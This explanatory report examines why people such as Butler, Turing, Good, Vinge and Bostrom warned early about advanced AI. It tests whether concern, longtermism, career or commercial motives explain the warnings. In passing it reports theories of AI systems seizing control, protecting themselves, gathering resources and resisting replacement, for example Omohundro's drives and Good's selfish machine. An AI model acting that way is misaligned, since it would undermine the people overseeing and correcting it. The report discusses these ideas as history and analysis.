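# Why people gave early public warnings about artificial intelligence: concern for the long-run future and other motives

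## Who warned about advanced AI, and when

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could gravely harm or even end humanity go back at least to the early 1950s, and in a looser form to 1863. In autumn 2026, people were arguing about the motives behind such warnings. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that people inside the industry were giving them to attract investment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed.

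Both are claims about motive, meaning why a person spoke, which may differ from the argument that person gave. Dates can settle a small part of such a dispute by ruling out some motives. Nobody was selling chatbots in 1951, for example, so a warning from that year can't have been meant to promote one. But dates don't show what did motivate the people who spoke.

### A chronology

- 1863: Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, that machines would one day rule the world.
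- About 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), in which he expected machines to take control at some stage.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines could act too fast for people to stop them.
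- 1965: I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a clever enough machine would design still cleverer ones, and that people would need it to be docile.
- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not hand computers decisions that call for human judgement.
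- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence was perhaps thirty years away and would end the human era.
- 2000: Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened the human species.
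- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to build a powerful AI that stays benevolent.
- 2002: Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, put badly programmed superintelligence on a list of ways in which humanity could end.
- 2008: Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
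- 2008: Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, discussed the dangers of superhuman machines in his doctoral thesis. In 2011, by then a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide audience.
- 2014: Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a newspaper article in May, with two other physicists, that creating AI might be the last great event in human history. Hawking repeated the warning to the BBC in December.
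- 2014: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The later cases serve for comparison, because by then there were companies with something to gain.

- March 2023: Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter for a pause in the largest AI experiments, a letter that the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, compares with the alarm of 2026.
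- May 2023: The heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, alongside many academics. That same month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak more freely.
- 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started a non-profit organisation to warn about AI.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. As Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, notes, Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI.

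Most of the years in the first list are the dates of a person's best-known text, which isn't always their first warning. Good is the clearest example. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes him writing in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and Good (1962) already expected an explosive development in science once a machine could redesign itself. Wiener had delivered his article as a lecture on 27 December 1959. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first published remarks on the subject to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. To learn why Good or Vinge started warning, one has to begin with these earlier texts, because each man's concerns may have been different when he wrote them.

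The list is also selective. Muehlhauser's timeline includes more names, such as the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant. Muehlhauser then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, so he had some interest in showing that its worries had a long history, but he quotes the old texts at length and anyone can look them up. He also includes fiction, such as Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill nearly everyone. Plays and novels are poor evidence about motive, because a writer may use killer robots simply for drama.

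These fourteen people often gave warnings partly because they had read or met somebody who already had. Turing referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wiener cited Butler too, and complained that the public had laughed off Butler's prediction. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, and Vinge quoted Good. Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was looking forward to the merger of humans and robots. According to Muehlhauser, many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published had first come up on a mailing list, started in 1991, for extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Musk's remark about nuclear weapons came in a message recommending Bostrom's book.

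Few others gave such warnings. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes nearly all thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. It cites *Our Final Century* (2003), in which the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Rees's view is hard to fit into a simple account of motive, because he cared a great deal about human survival, the subject of the whole book, but didn't think much of this particular danger.

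### Why "early" ends in December 2015

In this report, an early warning is a public statement, made before December 2015, that advanced AI could gravely harm or end humanity. OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory that month as a non-profit, and gave the possible harms of AI as one reason for starting it. It later became one of the largest sellers of AI in the world. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Critics who called the warnings a sales pitch in 2026 mostly had these two companies in mind, but neither existed in 2014, so neither could have profited from warnings made then.

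The cutoff is imperfect, because an AI company with a worried co-founder already existed before it. DeepMind opened in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg wrote his thesis before DeepMind opened but made his 2011 remark afterward. Hawking had no stake in an AI company. Musk had invested in DeepMind and would soon help found OpenAI, so a business motive is easier to imagine for him than for the other early warners.

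Considering only warnings made before a certain date removes the suspicion that the speaker was promoting a product, but it doesn't exclude other rewards. Yudkowsky's institute had relied on donations since the early 2000s, Bostrom had a research institute at Oxford from 2005, and authors like to sell books. The cutoff also sorts statements rather than people, because someone who warned in 2008 with nothing to sell may well have warned again in 2023 with a lot to sell.

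Two of the fourteen, Butler and Weizenbaum, are borderline cases under the definition. Butler wrote about steam engines and watches, and Weizenbaum objected to what people do with ordinary computers. They belong in the chronology because later writers argued with them or built on them, but they are weak evidence that anyone foresaw the danger as people describe it now.

### Key terms

Superintelligence is AI that is, in Bostrom's words as quoted by Burden et al., "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Good had used "ultraintelligent machine" for much the same thing. Both definitions concern only the machine's ability, not how it works, whether it is conscious or what its goals are. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that runs much faster from a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight.

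Most of the people who feared such a machine expected it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and quickly surpass human ability. The key step in the argument is Good's observation that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. If a machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, it also surpasses them at designing machines, so its successor will be better still.

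An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's future potential. Bostrom brought the phrase into use with his 2002 paper. Under the second half of the definition, a world where every human lives in comfort as the pet of a machine, with no prospect of ever being anything else, would count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. Katja Grace and colleagues used a similar pairing in a survey that Alexander cites, asking AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Researchers who gave a high probability were therefore not necessarily predicting that everyone would die.

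Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it has provided much of the money for AI safety research. Its first organisations were small charities in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009, for people who promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and in 2012 he and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky had already set up his institute in 2000 and Bostrom his in 2005, so effective altruism can't explain why either man began to warn about AI, though it may have done a lot to help them find money and listeners later.

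Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The strong version is that this is the overriding moral priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that we can affect whether they live and how their lives go.

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Philosophers had been writing about the moral weight of future generations for decades by then, Derek Parfit most influentially in 1984, but nobody had a name for the cluster of views. The usual phrase was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction", where x-risk is short for existential risk. That phrase also covers people whose reasons aren't longtermist, such as someone who wants to prevent human extinction because it would kill their children, rather than because it would prevent trillions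 of future lives.

All fourteen people on the early list published their warnings before the word "longtermist" existed, so none of them was joining a longtermist movement. It can still be fair to call one of them a longtermist, just as historians call Mary Wollstonecraft a feminist although she died before anyone used that word. But the label needs support from a passage in which the person uses the size or value of the future as a reason. Taking a long view isn't enough. Butler thought in ages and addressed "the well-wisher of his species", but said nothing about how many people might one day live. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes from 1988, did care about survival over cosmic spans of time. He concluded that humanity should hurry to build intelligent machines, despite the threat they posed, because a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving plagues and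 asteroids.

### What they were afraid of

It is easy to read the chronology as one message that people kept repeating until the world listened. The fears differ quite a lot.

Turing, Wiener and Good were mainly concerned with loss of control, where a machine does things that its makers can neither foresee nor stop. Wiener thought this could happen even with a machine no cleverer than its makers, if it acted faster than they did. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom later worked on the same problem in more detail.

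Weizenbaum feared that people would come to depend on machines and stop using their own judgement, which could do harm even if the machines never rebelled. Joy also took this fear seriously, and warned that robots, or a germ designed by a single malicious person, might cause human extinction. Vinge considered physical extinction possible, but suspected that it might not be the most frightening outcome.

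Butler thought people were breeding their own successors by improving machines a little every day, much as natural selection had improved animals. Once the machines were supreme, man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected them to be kind owners, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, and he even supposed that people might be better off. Yet his letter ends by demanding war to the death against every machine. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of this, since he also regrets the lack of "a fertile union between two steam engines". But there is real unease under the joke, especially where he remarks that if people can no longer give up their machines, their servitude has already begun.

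These differences matter when inferring motive. Someone who worries about dependence may be thinking only of students or patients, and needs no opinion about the far future. Loss of control is a normal concern in engineering work. Extinction is bad under almost any moral outlook, so a person's warning about it is weak evidence of which outlook they held.

### The motives on offer

People have proposed six main explanations for the early warnings about AI. None of them would settle whether AI is dangerous, because people's motives for giving a warning don't determine whether it is true.

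Out of scientific and professional concern, people who understand a technology might follow an argument where it leads and feel a duty to report what they find. Hopes for a technological future are mainly associated with transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Someone who longs for superhuman machines has reason to think hard about how they might go wrong. To people committed to the long-run future, even a small chance of extinction would seem worth a life's work. Others might fear for themselves, their families and other people now alive, which requires no philosophy, only the belief that the danger could arrive soon enough. Some might be motivated by career and reputation, since raising an alarm can bring attention, grants, posts and standing. Companies might seek commercial advantage, either by impressing investors and customers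 with the power of their product or through regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by shutting out competitors.

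## How motives can be tested

People easily confuse the motive for a warning with its justification (the argument the speaker offered) and its effect (what happened because others heard it). The historian Quentin Skinner (2021), in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, adapts an example from the philosopher P. F. Strawson that helps to distinguish them. A policeman sees a skater on a pond and says that the ice over there is very thin. The words have a meaning, and in saying them the policeman may also be warning the skater. The remark may then frighten the skater, or merely irritate them.

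The example leaves out the policeman's motive. He may like skaters, or he may want to avoid the paperwork that follows a drowning. His motive changes neither the warning nor the thickness of the ice.

Skinner distinguishes intention from motive in another essay, which appeared in Spanish as *Motivos, intenciones e interpretación* (2009). A writer's intentions concern what the writer was doing, such as joking or writing in earnest, while the motives are what prompted the writer to do it. Knowing the motives does not settle whether the words are true. Some literary critics had argued that an author's intentions cannot be known. Skinner approaches an old text by working out how people should have understood it when it appeared.

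Asking what motivated Butler's warning makes sense only if his letter of 1863 was meant as one. Its mixture of alarm and jokes might be a warning, a parody of Darwin or both, and Skinner counts irony among the hardest cases for an interpreter. To decide, one would compare the letter with what other people were writing about Darwin at the time and with what readers of The Press were used to finding there.

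Confusing motive with effect is the more common mistake in arguments about AI companies. David Karpf avoids it in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), though he is scathing about the people who gave warnings that September. Karpf thinks these insiders believe what they say and that one by-product of their warnings is another round of marketing hype. Both can be true, so the hype alone does not show that the speakers wanted it.

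Even a correctly identified motive may explain only part of a person's career. Separate evidence is needed for why someone first warned (origin), why they kept warning (persistence) and why others listened or paid (uptake). A critic who shows that rich donors paid for AI safety research in the 2010s has explained something about uptake, but hasn't shown that money had anything to do with Good's worries in 1959.

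### Asking people why they did it

Asking people why they spoke may not reveal their motives, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, drawing on a large body of experiments. In one of their own, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied that position had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

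In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered word-association questions. Learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the answers the experimenters were hoping for, from 10% to 20%. For example, a student who had learned "ocean" and "moon" was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they rarely mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

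Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked about their reasons come up with a plausible theory of why anyone would do such a thing, rather than finding the cause by looking inward. A further experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, supports this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would sway a reader.

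The strangers' guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between .77 and .99 across the four qualities rated. The readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, correlating .94 with the details' real effects on their ratings, but the correlation was −.31 for how much they liked the applicant. In both cases, the readers' reports were no more accurate than the strangers' guesses.

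People's explanations of why they warned about AI are also less reliable because they usually come long after the warning. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. They also describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman in which a persuasive classmate changed high-school students' opinions about busing children to integrate schools. The students then misremembered their original opinions as much like their new ones, even though the experimenters had reminded them that their original answers were on file. In the same way, someone who became a longtermist in 2015 might sincerely but wrongly remember worrying about future generations in 2001.

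How far these findings apply to AI warnings is debatable. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments don't show that people can never be accurate. Critics reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking. Choosing stockings also takes only a few seconds, whereas someone who works on AI risk for twenty years has plenty of time to notice their motives.

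A reasonable compromise is to trust people's accounts of events more than their accounts of causes. Joy, for example, was in a good position to know what Kurzweil said in their 1998 conversation. It is much harder for anyone, including Joy, to know whether he would have written his 2000 essay without that conversation.

Another problem, besides memory, is that people choose the reasons they give to suit their listeners. The sociologist Max Weber defined a motive as whatever seemed to the actor or an observer to be an adequate ground for the conduct, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. In 1940, C. Wright Mills shifted attention from what drives people to the words they use to justify themselves to others. He argued that each social setting has its own stock of acceptable motives, which people learn to draw on. A researcher might therefore talk about future generations to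 philosophers, about children to parents and about reliable products to investors.

Mills's argument implies that one should compare what the same person told different audiences, and give more weight to a reason the audience wouldn't have liked. Different answers don't prove dishonesty, because someone with several real reasons will naturally mention the one the listener shares.

People also sometimes present unselfish motives as selfish ones. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures treat self-interest as something that both does and should drive behaviour, and that this leads people to talk as if they cared more about material gain than they do. For example, a founder who would have paid for safety research anyway may tell the board that it's good for business.

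### Guessing at self-interest

Even if people can't be relied on to explain their own motives, outsiders are biased too, because they tend to overestimate how much money motivates others. *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest* (Miller and Ratner, 1998) compared how much self-interest moves people with how much others think it does. In one study, according to the blog Experimental History, 63% of undergraduates said they would donate blood for nothing and 73% said they would for $15. They guessed that 32% of their peers would donate for nothing and 62% for $15. They therefore expected the money to make a difference of 30 percentage points to their peers, when it made a difference of 10 to their own answers, which could easily be chance.

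The original study was small, but *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick, Fillon and colleagues, 2021) successfully replicated it in two samples, with 800 people in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom. Participants overestimated the effect of payment by 0.59 standard deviations in one sample and 0.57 in the other. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

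An important weakness of these experiments is that they measure what people say they would do. Experimental History points out that only about 3% of people actually give blood, so many of the 63% overstated their willingness to donate. In a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people, offering real rewards for donating increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. People may overestimate the greed of others and also underestimate their own. The research is a good reason not to jump to self-interest as an explanation, but it doesn't rule it out in any particular case.

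People also disagree about what counts as self-interest. Prosocial World argues that self-interest does matter in politics, and that the distinction between a person's interests and their group's is something of an illusion. This may be partly right, but it makes the idea much harder to test. If self-interest includes the good of one's friends, profession and species, every warning about AI is self-interested. To be testable, a proposed motive, such as wanting to raise the price of shares one owns, has to be specific enough that some people would lack it.

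People may judge mixed motives especially harshly. Newman and Cain reported in 2014 that observers judge a choice as less ethical when it has both altruistic and commercial motives than when it is purely selfish, according to Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), who set out to replicate the finding. An audience that reacts this way will think worse of a company head who fears AI and profits from it than of one who only wants the profit. That disapproval is not evidence that the company head's fear is fake.

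### Five tests

Neither speakers' accounts of their own motives nor observers' hunches are reliable, so it helps to look at what people did, when they did it and what they lost by it. Five tests are useful, though none is conclusive.

The simplest test is timing. If someone warned about AI in 2008 and first owned shares in an AI company in 2015, those shares didn't prompt the warning. Alexander's defence of the company leaders relies on this test. But people also act on hopes of future reward. A graduate student might warn about AI in the hope of getting a book contract five years later, and someone who plans to start a company may promote its technology before registering it. This problem is more serious when people could have foreseen the reward. Someone might sensibly have planned a career in AI safety in 2014, but not in 1959.

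Timing also rules out only the motives whose dates we have checked. The wish to impress one's friends usually has no starting date, so timing can't rule it out. Early warnings also seem like stronger evidence than they are, because we remember the people who became prominent. Suppose many people toyed with worries about AI in 2005, for various reasons, and most drifted away while a few became prominent. Anyone who looks into the past of those few will find early warnings, but will miss the people who lost interest when no reward came.

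A second test is to compare private statements with public ones. Someone who exaggerates a danger to impress customers has little reason to repeat the exaggeration in a letter to a sibling. Finding the same fear in private papers is therefore evidence that the writer was not posing, but if the writer laughs at the fear in private, a claim of sincerity is very hard to defend. Private documents from before December 2015 are especially useful because they can also pass the timing test.

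But most private documents are written for a reader. An email to a possible co-founder is partly a recruiting pitch, and a message to a donor is partly a grant application. Executives know that their emails may be read in court. Alexander cites a 2013 conversation between Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, but the record of it was online within months, so the speakers may have had an audience in mind. Private documents that become public have also usually been released by someone who wanted to prove a point with them. Even an honest diary shows only what the writer believed about their own motives, and that belief can be wrong, as it was for Nisbett and Wilson's mostly honest subjects.

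Sacrifices are harder to fake, so giving up money, position or standing to warn people is strong evidence against any motive that the sacrifice would frustrate. Alexander uses this test when he points to employees who gave up valuable shares on leaving AI companies. A month earlier, Karpf had remarked that Coxon, who had just quit a well-paid job at Anthropic, would most likely have another one in AI safety within a week. Whatever the facts of that case, Karpf is right in principle that the test should consider the difference between what a person gave up and what they could expect to get instead.

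People can also gain something from a sacrifice. Kirgios, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*, studied people who turn down a payment they have already earned. Doing so lets them present their motives as pure after the fact, which improves their self-image. Giving up money is therefore good evidence that a person wanted something else more, but much weaker evidence of what that was. Someone who gives up a million dollars might do it for humanity, for their children or for the respect of a few friends.

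If early warners lost anything by speaking out, for most of them it was professional standing. That loss is hard to measure now because some choices that looked bad for a career at the time turned out well. Taking up machine superintelligence in 2001, for example, looks like a shrewd career move only in hindsight. People who damaged their careers with similar warnings and never recovered are also unlikely to appear in histories of the subject.

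Comparing people with different incentives avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require knowing any one person's mind. If commercial interest were behind the warnings, people who profit from AI companies should be more alarmed than people who don't. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Company marketing doesn't easily explain why over half of them put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, or why 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

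Still, the groups in such a comparison differ in more than their pay. Worried people may seek out jobs at companies that promise to be careful, or refuse to work at any AI company, and either choice will distort the result. Academics have incentives too, since raising alarm can bring them grants. Professors and company researchers may not form their opinions independently, because they read the same papers and go to the same conferences. A professor who ticks "10%" on a form has also only revealed a belief and hasn't warned anybody. The survey therefore shows that warners needn't have had a commercial reason to believe in the danger, but it doesn't explain why some believers speak up while others keep quiet.

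The remaining test, and the most direct, is to remove the supposed motive and see whether the person still warns. Would a founder still talk about extinction after selling their shares? Would a longtermist still work on AI if future people didn't count morally? If so, the motive wasn't necessary.

Asking people about their motives is of limited use, because they can be confidently wrong about what would change if one influence were missing. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had added to the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted that it would have. The same problem could affect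 interviews with people who signed open letters about AI.

A better test is to see whether people keep warning about AI after they lose the suspected motive, as when they retire, sell a company, lose their funding or abandon a philosophy. These cases are mostly evidence of why people continue, rather than why they started. Someone who has warned about AI for twenty years may carry on out of habit, or because stopping would be embarrassing, even if the original reason is gone. People who stop also tend to do so quietly, so those still warning are a biased sample.

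The test also fails when either of two motives would have been enough on its own. Someone might give a warning both because they fear for their children and because they believe the long-run future matters enormously. If they would still have given it without either one of these reasons, the test would lead to the false conclusion that neither mattered.

### A worked example

The tests are stronger in combination, and an example with invented numbers shows how much stronger. In the example, the head of an AI company warned about AI ten years before having any stake in it, and still gives warnings after the company has made them rich. One explanation is that concern about the danger motivated the warnings throughout, and another is that money did. Before any evidence is considered, the two explanations are equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1.

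Suppose that 30% of company heads motivated by concern would have warned about AI ten years before they had a stake in it, compared with 5% of those motivated by money, who might have been hoping for future business. An early warning is then six times as likely if the motive is concern. Multiplying even starting odds by this likelihood ratio of six gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of concern. Suppose also that 80% of those motivated by concern would keep warning once rich, compared with 40% of those motivated by money. This likelihood ratio of two raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

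This result depends heavily on the second ratio. Someone with a ten-year record of warnings may continue for fear of looking inconsistent, whatever made them start. If that fear raised the figure for the money-minded from 40% to 80%, continuing would not be evidence either way, and the odds would stay at 6 to 1. If warnings actually helped to sell the product, the figure could be higher than 80%, and continuing would be slight evidence against concern.

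A bigger problem is that many people might start warning out of concern and later continue partly because it pays. We can add this mixed motive as a third explanation, give all three the same starting probability, and assume that 30% of people with mixed motives would have warned early and 90% would continue once rich.

| Explanation | Warned ten years early | Still warns once rich | Both | Probability given the evidence |
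|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern throughout | 30% | 80% | 24% | 45% |
| Money throughout | 5% | 40% | 2% | 4% |
| Concern at first, then money too | 30% | 90% | 27% | 51% |

Concern alone is still twelve times as likely as money alone, but its probability has dropped from 92% to 45% without any new evidence. The existing evidence counted strongly against money alone but barely distinguished concern alone from a mixture of motives. The two-way comparison hid this because it treated all evidence against money as evidence for concern alone. It would have done the same for fame, friendship or intellectual curiosity if one of these had replaced concern in the comparison.

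It is usually more useful to ask which motives the evidence rules out at each stage of a person's career than to ask whether their warning was sincere or marketing.

### People who dismissed the risk

The same tests apply to people who said there was nothing to worry about, because reassuring the public can be as profitable as alarming it. A company may want customers, investors and legislators to believe its product is safe, and a researcher who needs grants to build AI has reason to prefer a calm public.

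Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. This is no better evidence of motive than the fact that Amodei runs an AI company and says he is worried. In both cases one would have to check whether the opinion came before the company. LeCun was dismissing such fears years before he had this company, although he was then working for Facebook, which also had a stake in AI.

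In the survey that Alexander cites, somewhat fewer than half of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. They came from the same mostly academic population as the worried majority, so their lower estimates are no easier to attribute to company money than the majority's higher ones.

Rees thought this danger was small, even though someone writing a book about threats to human survival would seem to benefit from every additional threat. It is hard to see what he had to gain from playing one down except a reputation for good sense, which is a modest incentive. A scientist probably lost nothing by dismissing the idea in 2003.

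Early warners left books and lectures, but their motives cannot be fully compared with those of early sceptics, because most people who thought the danger silly never said so. The sceptics who did publish may have had unusually strong reasons for doing so.

### Why motive does not settle truth

Accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a letter proved that I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines only to annoy a colleague, his argument for an intelligence explosion would be as strong as before, and anyone who wanted to refute it would still have to find fault with one of its steps. Proof that he had admirable motives wouldn't make his conclusion any more likely either.

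Motive matters when we have to take somebody's word. A skater who is warned by a policeman that the ice is thin, and can't test it, has to consider whether the policeman would have said the same about thick ice. If a speaker is ten times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is ten and the warning is strong evidence. If the speaker would give it either way, because alarm is good for business, the ratio is one and the warning is not evidence of danger.

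A warning with no value as evidence leaves the odds of the danger unchanged rather than lowering them. A warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when there was no danger. Critics sometimes overlook this when they conclude that a warning is probably false because the speaker has a reason to give it. Testimony that goes against a speaker's interests deserves extra weight, whether it comes from an employee whose shares would lose value or from a campaigner who admits that a danger they have emphasised is small.

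Good motives aren't enough to make someone a reliable witness either. Karpf's main complaint about the insiders of 2026 is that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to improving its members' reasoning, and that they have talked one another into extreme beliefs. If that is right, fifty sincere warnings from the community may be little stronger evidence than one, because all fifty rest on the same conversations. But this too is only a reason to give the testimony less weight. Anyone who used Karpf's account of how people came to hold the belief as enough, alone, to show that it is false would be committing the genetic fallacy again.

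Motives matter more when people have to take a warning on trust. Outsiders can't see an unreleased model, so they need a lot of trust to believe an employee who reports that it behaved alarmingly. Early warners rarely had secrets of this kind. Wiener, Good and Vinge mostly argued from premises that any reader could examine, so their motives matter less to whether we should believe them than those of company insiders do now. Their motives matter more where they relied on their own judgement. Vinge gave reasons for expecting superhuman intelligence, but the estimate of about thirty years was partly a hunch, and readers who couldn't check it could fairly ask what Vinge stood to gain from a short estimate.

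## Scientific curiosity and professional responsibility before 2001

The least cynical explanation for the early warnings is that people were led to them by their own work. Their motive could then be curiosity or a sense of responsibility, which should be distinguishable by what they did. Curious people follow an argument because it interests them, and may mention an alarming conclusion without asking anyone to act on it. People who feel responsible for a technology have reason to do more, such as telling the public, proposing precautions or refusing to take part. Before 2001 almost nobody could make a living by studying or warning about AI's dangers, so money is a weaker alternative explanation for these warnings than for later ones, and a weaker one than fame.

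### Butler and Turing

Butler was running a sheep farm when he wrote his 1863 letter about machines. He signed it "Cellarius", so it was unlikely to make him famous, and he had no machines to sell or be responsible for. He seems to have wanted to see what would happen if he applied Darwin's new theory to steam engines. He returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), which he first published anonymously. When reviewers took its chapters on machines as mockery of Darwin, he denied it in the preface to the second edition. His denial is some evidence that the letter wasn't a parody either, although he was defending a different text nine years later. Either way, interest in the analogy explains the letter better than any sense of duty.

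Turing was almost as playful. He opened his 1951 radio talk by disputing the common belief that no machine can think for you, and spent most of it on how a machine might learn from experience. He raised the possibility of machines taking control only at the end. He reasoned that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip people, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He proposed no safeguards. He predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but added that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

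The setting suited this tone. Turing was speaking on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester, whose regular panel included two of his wartime codebreaking colleagues, Max Newman and Peter Hilton. He had also enjoyed writing his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. In that paper, as quoted by Burden et al., Turing defended publishing conjectures because "they suggest useful lines of research".

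He was at least partly serious, however. In another BBC talk that year, he said that the danger of machines surpassing us was remote but could reasonably make people anxious. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Still, his main purpose was to persuade people that machines could think. The warning followed from that thesis, and he was willing to say so, but there is little sign that he spoke in order to protect anyone.

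### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's argument is more compact, and much of the later literature starts from it, including *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In a paragraph of his 1965 paper, quoted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, he concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

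The core of the argument is hard to dispute if such a machine is possible, but an explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and every new machine is 10% better than the one that designed it, the fiftieth successor scores more than 11,700. If instead the first improvement is worth 10 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, every machine still designs a better one, but none ever scores more than 120, so there is no explosion.

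In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument and makes explicit its missing assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Nobody knew in 1965 whether that was true.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described how to reach the first such machine. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought would be the main difficulty. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, but one to match the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it had been built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He recognised that machine intelligence might have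 a ceiling, though he bet against it. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead.

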